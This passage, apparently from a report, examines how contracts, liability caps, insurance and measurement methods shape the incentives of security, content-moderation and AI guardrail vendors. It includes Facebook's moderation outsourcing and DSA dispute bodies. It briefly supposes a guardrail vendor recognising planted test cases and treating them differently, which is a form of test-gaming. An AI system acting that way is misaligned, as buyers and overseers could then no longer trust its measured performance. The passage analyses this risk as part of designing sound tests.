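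Woods and Moore conclude that these warranties transfer too little risk to fix the market but do discourage exaggeration. A vendor that advertises protection against all attacks but warrants its product against only some of them shows careful buyers which attacks it doubts it can stop.

Contracts for outsourced security monitoring have offered even less. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) collects the terms of eight well-known providers. Trustwave refunded one day's charge for a failure, CenturyLink two days', and BT at most half a month's. IBM's premium service was an exception and paid up to $50,000 a month in compensation. A company that pays $9,000 a month for monitoring and suffers a $1 million breach would get back $300 under a one-day refund.

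### When the buyer can also prevent harm

One advantage of small refunds is that they leave the buyer with a strong reason to be careful. In 2013 criminals stole more than 100 million customer records from the retailer Target. Its security vendor, FireEye, had alerted Target to the attack, but Target didn't act, and the breach cost it $148 million. If FireEye had owed Target the full amount, Target would have had less reason to act on FireEye's alarms.

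Economists call this double moral hazard, because each side can save effort at the other's expense. Suppose a leak of customer records through the shop's chatbot would cost $100,000. The shop can spend $2,000 to restrict the chatbot's access to those records, lowering the chance of a leak by 4 percentage points. The guardrail vendor can spend $3,000 on a better detector, lowering it by another 5 points. Both are worth doing, since they reduce the average loss by $4,000 and $5,000.

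| Vendor pays the shop after a leak | Shop's net gain from restricting access | Vendor's net gain from a better detector |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| $55,000 | −$200 | −$250 |
| $100,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |

No payment from the vendor to the shop makes both investments worthwhile. Each dollar the vendor pays reduces the shop's loss by a dollar, so they cannot both face the whole $100,000. Only the shop invests if the vendor pays nothing, and only the vendor invests if it pays the full amount. If the vendor pays $55,000, neither invests.

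In some cases a moderate payment can get both sides to invest. But when each side can adjust its effort in small steps, no simple refund produces the best effort from both. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013) prove this for a provider with two clients in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*. A full refund leads the clients to make no effort, and adding a payment to an outsider after each breach doesn't solve the problem either.

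If only the provider's effort is hidden, the problem is much simpler. *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* finds that payment should then depend on performance, and that a constant fee is best if the client can observe the effort. Card fraud is close to this simpler case because once a merchant has handed over the decision to approve an order, the merchant can do less to prevent fraud on it. The merchant can still be careless about which orders it attracts. With the guarantee, the merchant in the earlier example makes its $60 profit on the jacket even if the buyer is a thief, so it has no reason to avoid promotions that attract thieves.

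#### Two ways to keep both sides careful

Lee and colleagues propose that after a breach, the provider should pay its other clients rather than the one that was breached. In the example, the shop would bear its own $100,000 loss, and the vendor would pay $100,000 to other shops. Both would then invest. The solution is mathematically neat but hard to sell, because a shop would be buying protection that pays out when its competitors are attacked, and it might even welcome those attacks. None of the contracts that Hui and colleagues collected works this way.

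Hui and colleagues favor making the vendor pay the full loss, but only if the client has done a specified amount to protect itself. In the example, the shop would receive $100,000 after a leak if it had restricted the chatbot's access, and nothing otherwise. The shop would spend the $2,000 to stay covered, and the vendor would improve the detector because it would be liable for the whole loss.

This arrangement requires the parties to agree in advance on how much the client should do, and someone to check after a breach whether the client did it. It still works if that check has small errors. Hui and colleagues also consider a contract that adjusts the payment to the client's exact level of effort, but that is harder to run. Many of the real contracts they collected have a similar condition, such as keeping contact details up to date, but offer a small refund.

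A cap on the vendor's liability weakens both solutions. If the cap were $55,000, the vendor would again choose not to improve the detector. Hui and colleagues show that, when liability is limited, contracts with conditions on the client still distort effort less than Lee and colleagues' arrangement does.

They also find that a plain guarantee works well when the client and provider protect separate parts of a system and the losses from each part are separate too. The provider can then pay in full for breaches of its own part. For instance, a guardrail vendor could cover losses on refunds its product approved, and leave the shop responsible for a database the guardrail doesn't monitor.

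These models assume that each side knows the other's costs and the effect of its effort, which real buyers and vendors rarely do. They also assume that breaches are discovered. *Outsourcing Information Security* instead assumes that neither side perfectly observes whether a breach has happened, which leads to its finding, described earlier, about providers that investigate themselves.

A more serious limitation for guardrails is that, in these models, more effort reduces breaches without blocking any honest users. A guardrail vendor facing full liability could improve its detector, as the models assume, or it could just lower the threshold and block more honest users. The buyer's duty of care doesn't prevent that, so a guardrail contract would also need something like Riskified's minimum approval rate.

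### Copyright promises and AI insurance

The best-known promise of this kind in AI concerns copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft said it would defend business customers if copyright owners sued them over the output of its Copilot products, and pay any judgment or settlement. The promise covered only customers who had used the guardrails and content filters built into those products. Microsoft later extended it to companies that build applications on its Azure OpenAI service, provided they took further steps such as testing the application and keeping certain filters on.

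This is structured much like the conditional contract that Hui and colleagues recommend. It sets a minimum level of strictness, because a customer that turns off a required filter may lose its indemnity. Microsoft supplies both the filter and the indemnity, so it can limit its own liability by making the filter stricter. If the filter wrongly blocks a harmless paragraph, the customer bears most of the harm. Microsoft therefore has an incentive toward rejection bias, though it also has to keep its products useful enough to sell.

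In copyright suits, as in card disputes, an injured outsider has a reason to come forward. A publisher that finds its text in a company's brochure can identify both the text and the company. However, Microsoft's promise does not help a shop whose chatbot grants a false refund or reveals an address, and it gives Microsoft no extra reason to improve the filters that might prevent those harms.

Insurers have begun to cover a wider range of AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for a single wrong answer. Such a trigger depends on a reliable measurement of the system's initial performance. It also rewards consistency rather than a well-chosen threshold, because a guardrail that was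 always too lenient would not have become worse.

Other insurers have moved in the opposite direction. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company that relies on its ordinary business insurance to pay for a guardrail's mistakes should check whether its policy includes such an exclusion.

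Insurers can influence how strict controls are by setting conditions for cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. This could reduce the bias toward approval among inspectors who compete for customers, since an insurer that certifies a bad system may have to pay for the harm it causes. But an insurer doesn't pay for the buyer's lost sales, so it would tend to prefer stricter controls than the buyer wants. An annual audit would also miss a threshold that someone changed a week later.

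### When liability moves only on paper

A promise to pay has little effect on a vendor that doesn't expect to pay much. Suppose a guardrail vendor promises the shop $50 for each missed harm. If people trace only 20% of missed harms to the guardrail, and exclusions rule out payment for half of those, the vendor expects to pay an average of $5 per missed harm. With the $0.10 approval fee from the earlier example, $5 happens to be close to the amount that produces the right threshold, but it is far too little to properly reward the vendor for improving its detector.

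Liability caps can reduce what the vendor pays much further. Security providers often limit their liability to twelve months' revenue from the service, according to Hui and colleagues, and standard AI service contracts have often had a similar limit. A shop that sends a guardrail a million requests a month, at a cloud price of $0.15 per 1,000 checks, pays $1,800 a year. At the middle setting, the guardrail misses 1,000 harms a month, each costing the shop $50. If someone traced every miss, the vendor would reach its annual cap after 36 of them, in a little over a day, and would pay nothing for further misses that year.

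Removing the liability cap without penalizing wrongful blocks would create the opposite problem. A vendor paid by usage earns its fee even when it blocks a request, so its safest policy would be to block everything.

The vendor would also have to charge for the risk. At the middle setting, covering all missed harm would cost it $50,000 per million requests, or 5 cents each, which is more than 300 times the usage price. Few buyers would pay that for questions about opening hours, but it might be reasonable for refund requests, where a wrong approval costs $50. For comparison, Riskified's average revenue works out at about 44 cents on a $200 order. A shop could buy a guarantee for refunds alone and pay by usage for everything else, if it could reliably prove that a refund was false.

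Even a generous promise is worth little if the vendor cannot pay. This risk is greater for guardrails than for card fraud because one new attack method might get past the same guardrail at many companies in the same week. A vendor with $20 million in assets that had promised $1 million to each of 200 customers could pay at most a tenth of what it owed if they all claimed the full amount.

An insurer can back the vendor's promise, as some did for the warranties that Woods and Moore studied. That makes payment more likely, but the insurer then pays for the vendor's mistakes. The vendor has a reason to improve only if it pays part of each claim itself or its premium goes up after a bad year.

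## Content moderation contracts

Content moderators do by hand much of what a guardrail does automatically. Hundreds of times a day, they decide whether a post stays up under rules the platform wrote. Large platforms have bought this work from outsourcing firms for more than a decade, so these contracts are one of the closest precedents for buying safety decisions in bulk.

### What Facebook paid its vendors

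Facebook, now part of Meta, has hired at least ten consulting and staffing firms since 2012 to review posts. A 2021 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Irish Times as *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, found that Facebook's contracts with Accenture, the largest of these firms, were worth at least $500 million a year, including some services other than moderation. Accenture employed more than a third of Facebook's 15,000 moderators. Another firm, TaskUs, earned $150 million a year from Facebook, a third of its business. Cognizant had a two-year contract worth $200 million, according to CRN's *Cognizant Getting $200M From Facebook To Moderate Violent Content*.

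An outsourcing firm can charge by the hour, by the reviewer or by the item. These reports give annual totals but not the unit or the rate, which affect the vendor's incentives more. The best public account of the work itself is *The Trauma Floor*, for which the journalist Casey Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant's site in Phoenix, Arizona. Moderators there earned $15 an hour, and one made up to 400 decisions a day. Over an eight-hour shift, wages come to 30 cents per decision for a moderator who makes 400 decisions and 60 cents for one who makes 200.

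If Cognizant had charged 70 cents an item, it would have made $160 a day after wages from the faster moderator and $20 from the slower one. If it had charged $25 an hour, it would have made $80 a day from either. Charging by the hour or by the reviewer removes the reward for rushing but, like other usage pricing, does not reward accuracy. Buyers therefore add targets for speed and accuracy.

Facebook set Cognizant an accuracy target of 95%. The Phoenix site never met it for a sustained period and was at about 92% in early 2019. Outsource Accelerator reports that the contractual target at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, was 98%, and Business Insider India reports that the site usually scored about 92%. It is not publicly known whether Facebook cut Cognizant's pay for these misses. Later in 2019, after press coverage of low pay and damage to moderators' mental health, Cognizant announced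 that it was leaving content moderation. It expected to lose at least $240 million in revenue.

Facebook was also tightening its contracts at the time. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019), Facebook promised standard terms for all vendors and regular audits of their compliance. The terms concerned the care of workers, so they would not necessarily have made moderation more accurate.

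### What moderators had to worry about

A moderator on an hourly wage earns the same for removing a post as for leaving it up, so the wage doesn't bias them toward either decision. The threat of dismissal mattered more than the wage. Moderators in Phoenix risked losing their jobs if their accuracy fell below 95%, and Accenture's moderators said they faced the same threshold.

The Phoenix site averaged about 92%, so the typical moderator there was probably below the required score. Cognizant kept its contract with much the same score, but managers could have used it as grounds to dismiss a large share of the staff. Three former moderators told Newton that the retraining program often served as a pretext for pushing people out.

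Phoenix moderators had no formal quota, but when one moderator who made up to 400 decisions a day fell into the 200s, managers asked him to explain why. Asking an expert about a difficult post also slowed him down. At Accenture's site in Austin, Texas, one moderator reviewed 500 to 700 posts a shift, or one every 41 to 58 seconds without breaks. Facebook told its vendors not to press moderators to meet quotas. Moderators said the constant measurement of their accuracy was just as stressful, according to a Washington Post story carried by HeraldNet.

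Facebook told Newton that such stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five Phoenix workers who volunteered to speak to him said they felt safe and supported, though their boss was sitting beside them. The accounts of working conditions therefore conflict, but Cognizant's method of calculating the accuracy score is undisputed.

### Accuracy as agreement

Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions. A second Cognizant employee, who earned $1 an hour more, decided those cases again. Facebook's own staff then checked some of the second reviewer's decisions. The score was essentially the rate of agreement. One moderator told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant was scored as "correct".

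Suppose a moderator and an auditor review the same 1,000 posts and agree on 950. They are both wrong about 60 of those 950, and the moderator is right about 20 of the 50 they disagree on. The moderator scores 95% for agreement with the auditor, but only 910 of the moderator's decisions (91%) are right.

The score also changes how a moderator should handle a doubtful post. The moderator keeps the point by matching the auditor's decision, so the best choice is to remove the post when the auditor is more than 50% likely to remove it, regardless of how much harm it might do. In the shop example, by contrast, the buyer wanted to block anything with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. Predicting the auditors leads to the right decision if they apply the buyer's threshold consistently, but if they are too lenient, moderators who want to keep their jobs will be too.

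An accuracy target that counts missed harmful posts and wrongful removals equally creates another problem when most posts are harmless, as a policy manager in Phoenix said they were. If 50 posts in 1,000 break the rules, a moderator who leaves everything up scores 95% but misses every harmful post. To prevent this, the target needs a separate figure for each kind of error.

Mistakes in the policy itself do not affect moderators' scores. Facebook's rules allowed a post saying that autistic people should be sterilized, because autism was not a protected characteristic. A moderator who removed it would have lost a point. Some rules did not come from Facebook. Three former moderators said that when the policy did not explicitly cover sexual images of choking, a team leader allowed them unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators and auditors at one site could agree perfectly on such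 a rule without Facebook knowing it existed.

Facebook was also slow to learn about such gaps. Every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook. The Austin moderator said Accenture's workers risked a reprimand if they went directly to Facebook, although Facebook said anyone could raise a concern.

The score can also understate how well moderators do. A moderator who correctly removed a harmful post but chose the wrong reason lost a point. Guidance changed almost daily, and six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction appeared at the top of their feed.

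#### Disputes over the score

Small samples made the score noisy. If the auditor checks 50 decisions, three disagreements give the moderator a score of 94%. A moderator who agrees with auditors 97% of the time in the long run has about a 19% chance of scoring below 95% in any given week.

Moderators therefore had good reason to contest each error, which they called "getting the point back". They were not officially allowed to lobby auditors in person, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One said moderators had tried to intimidate him in the parking lot five or six times in a year, and he began carrying a gun to work. Intimidation gives an auditor a reason to agree with the moderator even when the policy is clear.

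Cognizant employed the auditors, so it too could have gained from generous marking. But its score stayed below the target, and it had recently made appeals harder by requiring an expert's approval before an auditor would see them. This suggests that Cognizant was not doing everything it could to inflate its score.

A guardrail buyer can have the same problem even if it employs no moderators. If the vendor's own reviewers label the test cases, the product's "accuracy" is how often it agrees with those reviewers. Neither Facebook nor Cognizant appears to have published results from having two reviewers judge the same post independently, so it is also hard to tell from the scores how often careful reviewers would disagree.

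### Who pays for an outside appeal

Since 2024, European users have been able to take moderation disputes to outside bodies under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Users can choose any certified body that covers their kind of dispute. They can challenge the removal of their own posts or a platform's refusal to remove someone else's. The decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage in good faith.

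The European Commission explains that the platform pays all the fees when the user wins a dispute. Platforms pay nearly as much when they win, so the fees do little to penalize bad moderation. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), Appeals Centre Europe, a large dispute body based in Dublin, planned to charge €95 per case. The platform would have paid the full €95 if the user won, and €90 if the user lost and forfeited a €5 deposit. Appeals Centre Europe now lets users submit disputes for free.

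Other bodies have more complicated prices. ADR Center's *Service Fees* bases charges on how far a case gets and how long it takes. The dispute body at the Austrian regulator RTR (2026) charges according to how quickly the platform responds.

| Body | Fee to the platform per case |
|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe (2024 plan) | €95, less the user's €5 if the platform wins |
| ADR Center | Nothing if inadmissible, €250 if the platform reverses itself or settles first, €500 for a standard decision, up to €1,500 for a complex one |
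| RTR | €51.69 for a full response within 14 days, rising to €465.21 after 45 days, with €310.14 more for an empty or late response |

None of these bodies earns more by ruling for the user, so they lack the direct incentive of Medicare's reviewers, who earn money only from denials. But ADR Center earns nothing from a case it declares inadmissible, which gives it a reason to accept doubtful cases. Its fees also give platforms a reason to concede even when they believe they were right, because conceding before the decision can save them €250. RTR's fees instead encourage platforms to cooperate, since a slow response can cost nine times as much as a quick one.

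#### The argument about bias

In *A Self-Regulatory Race to the Bottom through Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), published before the law took effect, Daniel Holznagel warned of a "built-in bias" in dispute settlement bodies. These bodies depend on fees and need users to bring them cases, so they may rule in users' favor to attract them. Holznagel expected most bodies to favor people whose posts had been removed, though some might specialize in complaints about posts left up. New York's vehicle inspectors had a similar reason to please the drivers who chose them.

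The law gives some protection against this by barring staff pay that depends on the outcome of a case and fees that exceed the body's costs, so an extra case should bring little or no profit. When the Irish media regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe, it found that staff pay depended on neither the number of disputes nor their outcome (Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025)). The regulator also had to consider the opposite worry, because the centre's initial funding came from a trust that Meta had set up, and it concluded that the centre was independent of Meta.

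Platforms and their advisers are less satisfied. Freshfields, a law firm that advises platforms, says in *DSA decoded #8* (2025) that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable cost and how regulators will treat bodies that are clearly run for profit. In its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), the technology industry association CCIA asked for guidance on fees and safeguards against abuse.

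The bodies often rule against platforms. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It saw the disputed content in only 2,907 of these cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content. Counting the defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88%, so a buyer should ask which cases an overturn rate includes.

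The rate also depends on the kind of dispute.

| What the user challenged | Platform overturned, where the body saw the content |
|---|---|
| A post left up | 63% |
| A post removed | 52% |
| A suspended account | 35% |

These results don't fit the prediction that the bodies would mainly favor people whose posts had been removed. Apart from the suspension cases, they could fit a bias toward whoever complains. Users lost most of the suspension cases, the most common type of dispute, but there were fewer than 150 of those decisions, and platforms may have supplied content mainly when they expected to win.

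User Rights, a German body, reports higher rates, finding the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. Eder, Russo and colleagues present these figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* as evidence that outside review is valuable. Some of them work for User Rights, and the rest for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

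Users choose which decisions to challenge, so a high overturn rate does not prove bias. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and won 68% of them. A better test of bias would give a random sample of the same disputes to reviewers whose income does not depend on users' choices, without telling them how the first body ruled.

The fees also seem too small to change how platforms behave. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account disputes, even though withholding it meant losing by default. Losing has little consequence because the decisions aren't binding. By User Rights' measure, platforms' final handling of content matched its recommendations in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Platforms pay for each dispute whether they win or lose, so the surest way to save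 money is to have fewer disputes. They could do this by moderating better, but also by not telling users that the dispute bodies exist, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms still do too little to inform them.

### Replacing contractors with AI

Meta is the clearest case of a platform replacing contracted reviewers with AI. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police (The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026)). By mid-2026, language models had replaced half of its requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for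 some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta runs these systems itself, so they have no public price. A platform that buys moderation software instead usually pays by volume, like the guardrail buyers described earlier. At AWS's rate of $0.15 per 1,000 text units, a check costs about one two-thousandth of the 30 cents a fast Phoenix moderator earned per decision. This comparison overstates the software's advantage, because human moderators mostly saw the posts that automatic filters could not settle, including videos. Still, a platform could use a much more expensive model and spend less than it would on human moderators.

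Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently performed better than its existing methods, according to Social Media Today. In early tests, they found twice as much sexual solicitation as human review teams and cut error rates by more than 60%, daily.dev reports. If the starting point was the 8% disagreement rate in Phoenix, a 60% cut would bring it to about 3%. But a model trained on auditors' past decisions would be very good at predicting their decisions, so it could agree with auditors more often than human moderators do while repeating every mistake in the policy across all posts, rather than just one moderator's share.

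Appeals provide a partly separate check. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years. Maynard calculates from the platforms' reports that, in the second half of 2025, they fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided. The two figures may cover different platforms or count partial reversals differently, so the higher second figure does not show that AI made moderation worse.

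Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole. If a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 1% of the removals, and 30% of those appeals succeed, the platform has admitted to 3,000 mistakes. Nobody knows how many of the 990,000 removals that users didn't appeal were wrong, or how many harmful posts stayed up without a complaint.

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing moderation quality under different payment rules. Meta may be able to do one from its own records, because it has had many vendors applying the same policies. If some charged by the item and others by the hour, independent reviewers could decide a random sample of each vendor's cases again without knowing which vendor had handled them. The comparison would have to account for language and type of content, since reviewing Polish hate speech is harder than reviewing English spam.

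## Checking whether the control works

Under an outcome contract, the buyer pays for measured results, so measurement errors become billing errors. Buyers who pay by usage also need to measure results to decide whether to keep the vendor.

| Method | Errors it can reveal | What it leaves out | How a vendor could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Missed harms that someone notices | Unnoticed harms and all wrongful blocks | Investigate incidents itself, or define them narrowly |
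| Appeals | Wrongful blocks that someone contests | Customers who give up, and all missed harms | Make appeals slow, or decide them itself |
| Random review | Both kinds, if the buyer samples passed and blocked requests | Harms that reviewers can't recognize from the record | Choose the sample, supply the reviewers or withhold logs |
| Planted test cases | Both kinds, on the planted cases | New attacks, and the number of real ones | Recognize the tests and treat them differently |
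| Outside red-teaming | Missed harms from new attacks | How often real attackers succeed, and usually wrongful blocks | Choose the team, the scope or the version it tests |

Incident reports and appeals take little effort to gather because other people do the searching, but both are incomplete in the same way. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. They point out that many harms go unreported, that some users don't report material they were looking for, and that rare harms produce too few reports to track. Confirmed user reports were only weakly correlated with what users actually saw.

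A vendor's headline statistics can also hide missed harms. Facebook (2021) said that, of the hate speech it removed, it found over 97% before anyone reported it, but acknowledged that this figure did not show what it was missing. Overall accuracy has the same flaw here as in the moderators' scores, since 99% of the shop's requests would be handled correctly with no guardrail at all, slightly more than with the middle setting. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend two separate figures: the share of harmful content a system catches, and the share of its removals that are correct. They warn that companies free to choose a measure may choose the one that makes them look best.

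### Reviewing a random sample

Checking blocked requests is cheap. The middle setting blocks 18,900 requests per million, of which 9,900 (52%) are legitimate. If the shop reviews 400 randomly chosen blocked requests, it can estimate the legitimate share to within about 5 percentage points. This would cost $200, assuming $0.50 per review.

A high share of wrongful blocks doesn't necessarily mean the setting is wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook are correct. In the shop example, only 78% of blocks are correct even at the lenient setting, which costs the shop far more than the middle one.

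Checking passed requests is much more expensive. The middle setting passes 981,100 requests, and only 1,000 of them (about 0.1%) are missed harms. To find 30 of these, the shop would have to review about 29,400 requests, which would cost about $14,700, compared with the $150 usage fee in the earlier example. Even then, the 95% range for total missed harms would be about 670 to 1,430, so the guardrail could be catching anywhere from 86% to 93% of attacks.

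The shop can halve this cost if it has the guardrail's risk scores. The strict setting would have blocked another 40,300 requests, including 700 of the 1,000 missed harms. The shop can review about 3,500 of these requests and 11,100 of the rest, then weight each group's results by the group's size. This gives the same precision for about $7,300. Wei and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling, and Pinterest uses a finer version that is more likely to sample riskier and more widely seen posts. The shop still has to sample the low-scoring group, because an attack that the vendor's detector doesn't recognize will have a low score.

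A second model that predicts the guardrail's mistakes could also direct reviewers to doubtful cases. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), such models found errors on kinds of data they had not trained on, but they generally helped less when the guardrail was more accurate.

Language models can do much of the reviewing. Dobi and colleagues report that they cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than 90%, with accuracy close to that of human reviewers. But when harm is rare, even a very accurate reviewer can distort the result. Suppose a reviewer recognizes 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 175 of the 29,400 requests, 147 of them wrongly, and the shop would estimate 5,850 missed harms instead of 1,000. A standard formula corrects for this:

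true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of harmful requests the reviewer recognizes, and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the shop believes f is 0.4% when it is really 0.5%, its corrected estimate will still be twice the true number. Having people re-check all 175 flagged requests is safer and costs little.

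Human reviewers make mistakes too. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. Changes in reviewers' training can also affect the figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in several kinds of harmful content largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures. A company that changes its reviewers' instructions should have them relabel part of an old sample to see how much the new instructions alter the results.

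### Planted cases and red teams

The shop can test the guardrail with planted cases, whose right answers it already knows. It can send 400 harmful requests of its own through the guardrail and count how many pass. If 40 pass, the miss rate is 10%, give or take about 3 points. If the shop also knows that the guardrail correctly blocked 9,000 real attacks, it can estimate that roughly 680 to 1,340 others got through, which is about as precise as the estimate from the $14,700 review. Even 100 planted cases would usually reveal a large change in strictness, since the middle setting would miss about 10 of them and the lenient setting about 30.

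Planted cases only work as a test if they resemble real attacks. One guardrail scored 91.0% on published test prompts but only 33.8% on newly written ones, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025). If 40% of real attacks got past the shop's guardrail, rather than the 10% the planted cases suggest, it would miss 6,000 attacks for every 9,000 it blocked.

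The vendor might also recognize planted cases, for example because they all come from one account or arrive in a burst, and apply a stricter setting to them. The shop can make this harder by sending a few each day through ordinary customer accounts and basing them on recent attacks. It should also occasionally review a random sample of real cases. If the review finds far more missed harms than the planted cases imply, either the planted cases are too easy or the vendor is treating them differently.

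Outside red-teamers look for attacks the shop hasn't thought of. A single success shows a weakness exists, but their success rate is weak evidence about real attackers, because red-teamers choose their targets and adapt as they go. Their findings are probably most useful as a source of new planted cases.

### Estimating the traced share

A buyer that wants to estimate what share of missed harms its staff trace to the guardrail needs to find missed harms independently, then check how many of them the staff had traced to it.

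The inspector general of the US health department ran a similar check on hospitals. Reviewers had already identified 299 cases of harm among 770 Medicare patients, and the inspectors asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. Hospitals provided information on 266 of the cases, from which the inspectors estimated that hospitals nationwide had failed to record 49% of such harms, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

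In 46% of the unrecorded cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* notes that hospitals often defined harm narrowly. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the recorded cases to outside authorities but reported only five (HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*).

The shop could check its incident log for the 30 missed harms that its random review found. If staff had traced three of them to the guardrail, the traced share would be about 10%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Looking up each case is still worthwhile because it shows why staff missed the others.

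Dividing the number of traced incidents by the estimated total gives a better estimate of the traced share. If staff traced 100 missed harms from the same million requests, and the estimated total from the review is 670 to 1,430, the traced share is between 7% and 15%. In the earlier example, the vendor had to expect to pay $5.10 per missed harm. The contract should therefore set the vendor's liability at about $51 per traced harm, although the data are consistent with anything from $34 to $73. Some harms take months to surface, so the shop should wait for late reports before doing this calculation.

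### Paying on a noisy test

To get the vendor to spend $10,000 on the better detector from the earlier example, which misses 5% of attacks instead of 10%, the shop could offer a bonus for doing well on planted cases. The bonus has to be larger than $10,000, because the better detector will sometimes fail the test and the cheaper one will sometimes pass:

smallest bonus = extra cost / (chance the better detector passes − chance the cheaper one passes)

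| Planted attacks | Misses allowed | Better detector passes | Cheaper detector passes | Smallest bonus | Average payment for the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 76% | 25% | $19,600 | $14,900 |
| 400 | 28 | 97% | 2% | $10,600 | $10,300 |

The larger test lowers the average payment by about $4,600, which is probably far more than 350 extra planted cases would cost.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) prove a more general version of this result in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. They study a buyer who wants a provider to use its best language model but sees only a noisy quality score for each answer. They prove that the payment rule with the lowest maximum payment is the best statistical test for telling the models apart, multiplied by a sum of money that grows as the models become harder to distinguish.

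The buyer needs to know how often each model earns each score, but only needs an upper limit on the difference in their costs. In calculations with Llama 2 models, now long outdated, not knowing the exact costs raised the largest payment by 1.7% when the buyer wanted to minimize that, or the average payment by 15% when the buyer wanted to minimize the average. The theory assumes the provider simply maximizes profit.

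It also assumes that the provider can only choose which model to use, but a guardrail vendor can also lower its threshold. At the strict setting, the old detector misses only 3% of attacks and would almost certainly win the bonus. The shop should therefore plant harmless requests too. If the bonus also required the guardrail to block no more than 10 of 400 harmless requests, a vendor at the strict setting would have about a 1% chance of meeting that condition.

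Testing can also cost more than it is worth. In an example from *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a better model adds $2 of value and costs the provider $1 more, but the buyer must spend $1 on an inspection to find out which model the provider used, which uses up the rest of the gain. Inspecting at random is cheaper, and in theory the buyer could inspect less and less often by promising larger and larger rewards for good results. No vendor would believe that promise for long, so Saig and colleagues suggest limits, such as never letting an inspection raise the payment above what the vendor gets without one. A guardrail buyer could do this by paying the fee by default and deducting from it when a random review goes badly.

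### When the buyer can leave at any time

Those contracts assume a fixed duration, but guardrail buyers can often cancel. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that cancellation can undermine two natural payment rules. If the provider is paid only when every task succeeds, and the buyer leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure. The provider is then never paid, so it might as well use its cheapest model. Payment per success can fail when the buyer leaves after the first success, because the provider earns one fee whichever model it uses.

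The paper illustrates the second problem with data on 50 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% at about 54 cents per attempt, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at about 16 cents. Reaching one success costs an average of 89 cents with Opus and 32 cents with Sonnet, so a provider paid once would prefer Sonnet, however large the fee.

Their main theorem gives the contract with the lowest maximum payment that works whenever the buyer leaves. The provider receives a fixed sum at the end if its record is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. For these two models, the provider is paid if about 56% or more of the tasks succeeded. The sum is the largest value, over all the rules the buyer might use to decide when to leave, of

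extra cost of the promised model / how well the results distinguish the two models

The bottom of this fraction runs from 0, when the results are no help, to 1, when they settle the question.

An honest provider can still go unpaid, because the buyer pays nothing if it leaves after one failed task, and Opus fails 39% of the time. The contract can cap the chance of refusing an honest provider in return for a larger payment. But one failure is weak evidence, and the paper's formulas imply that if the buyer may leave after one task, no payment can both give the provider the right incentive and keep that cap at 78% or lower. A guardrail contract could avoid this by treating each month's planted cases as a single step, which the paper's model allows.

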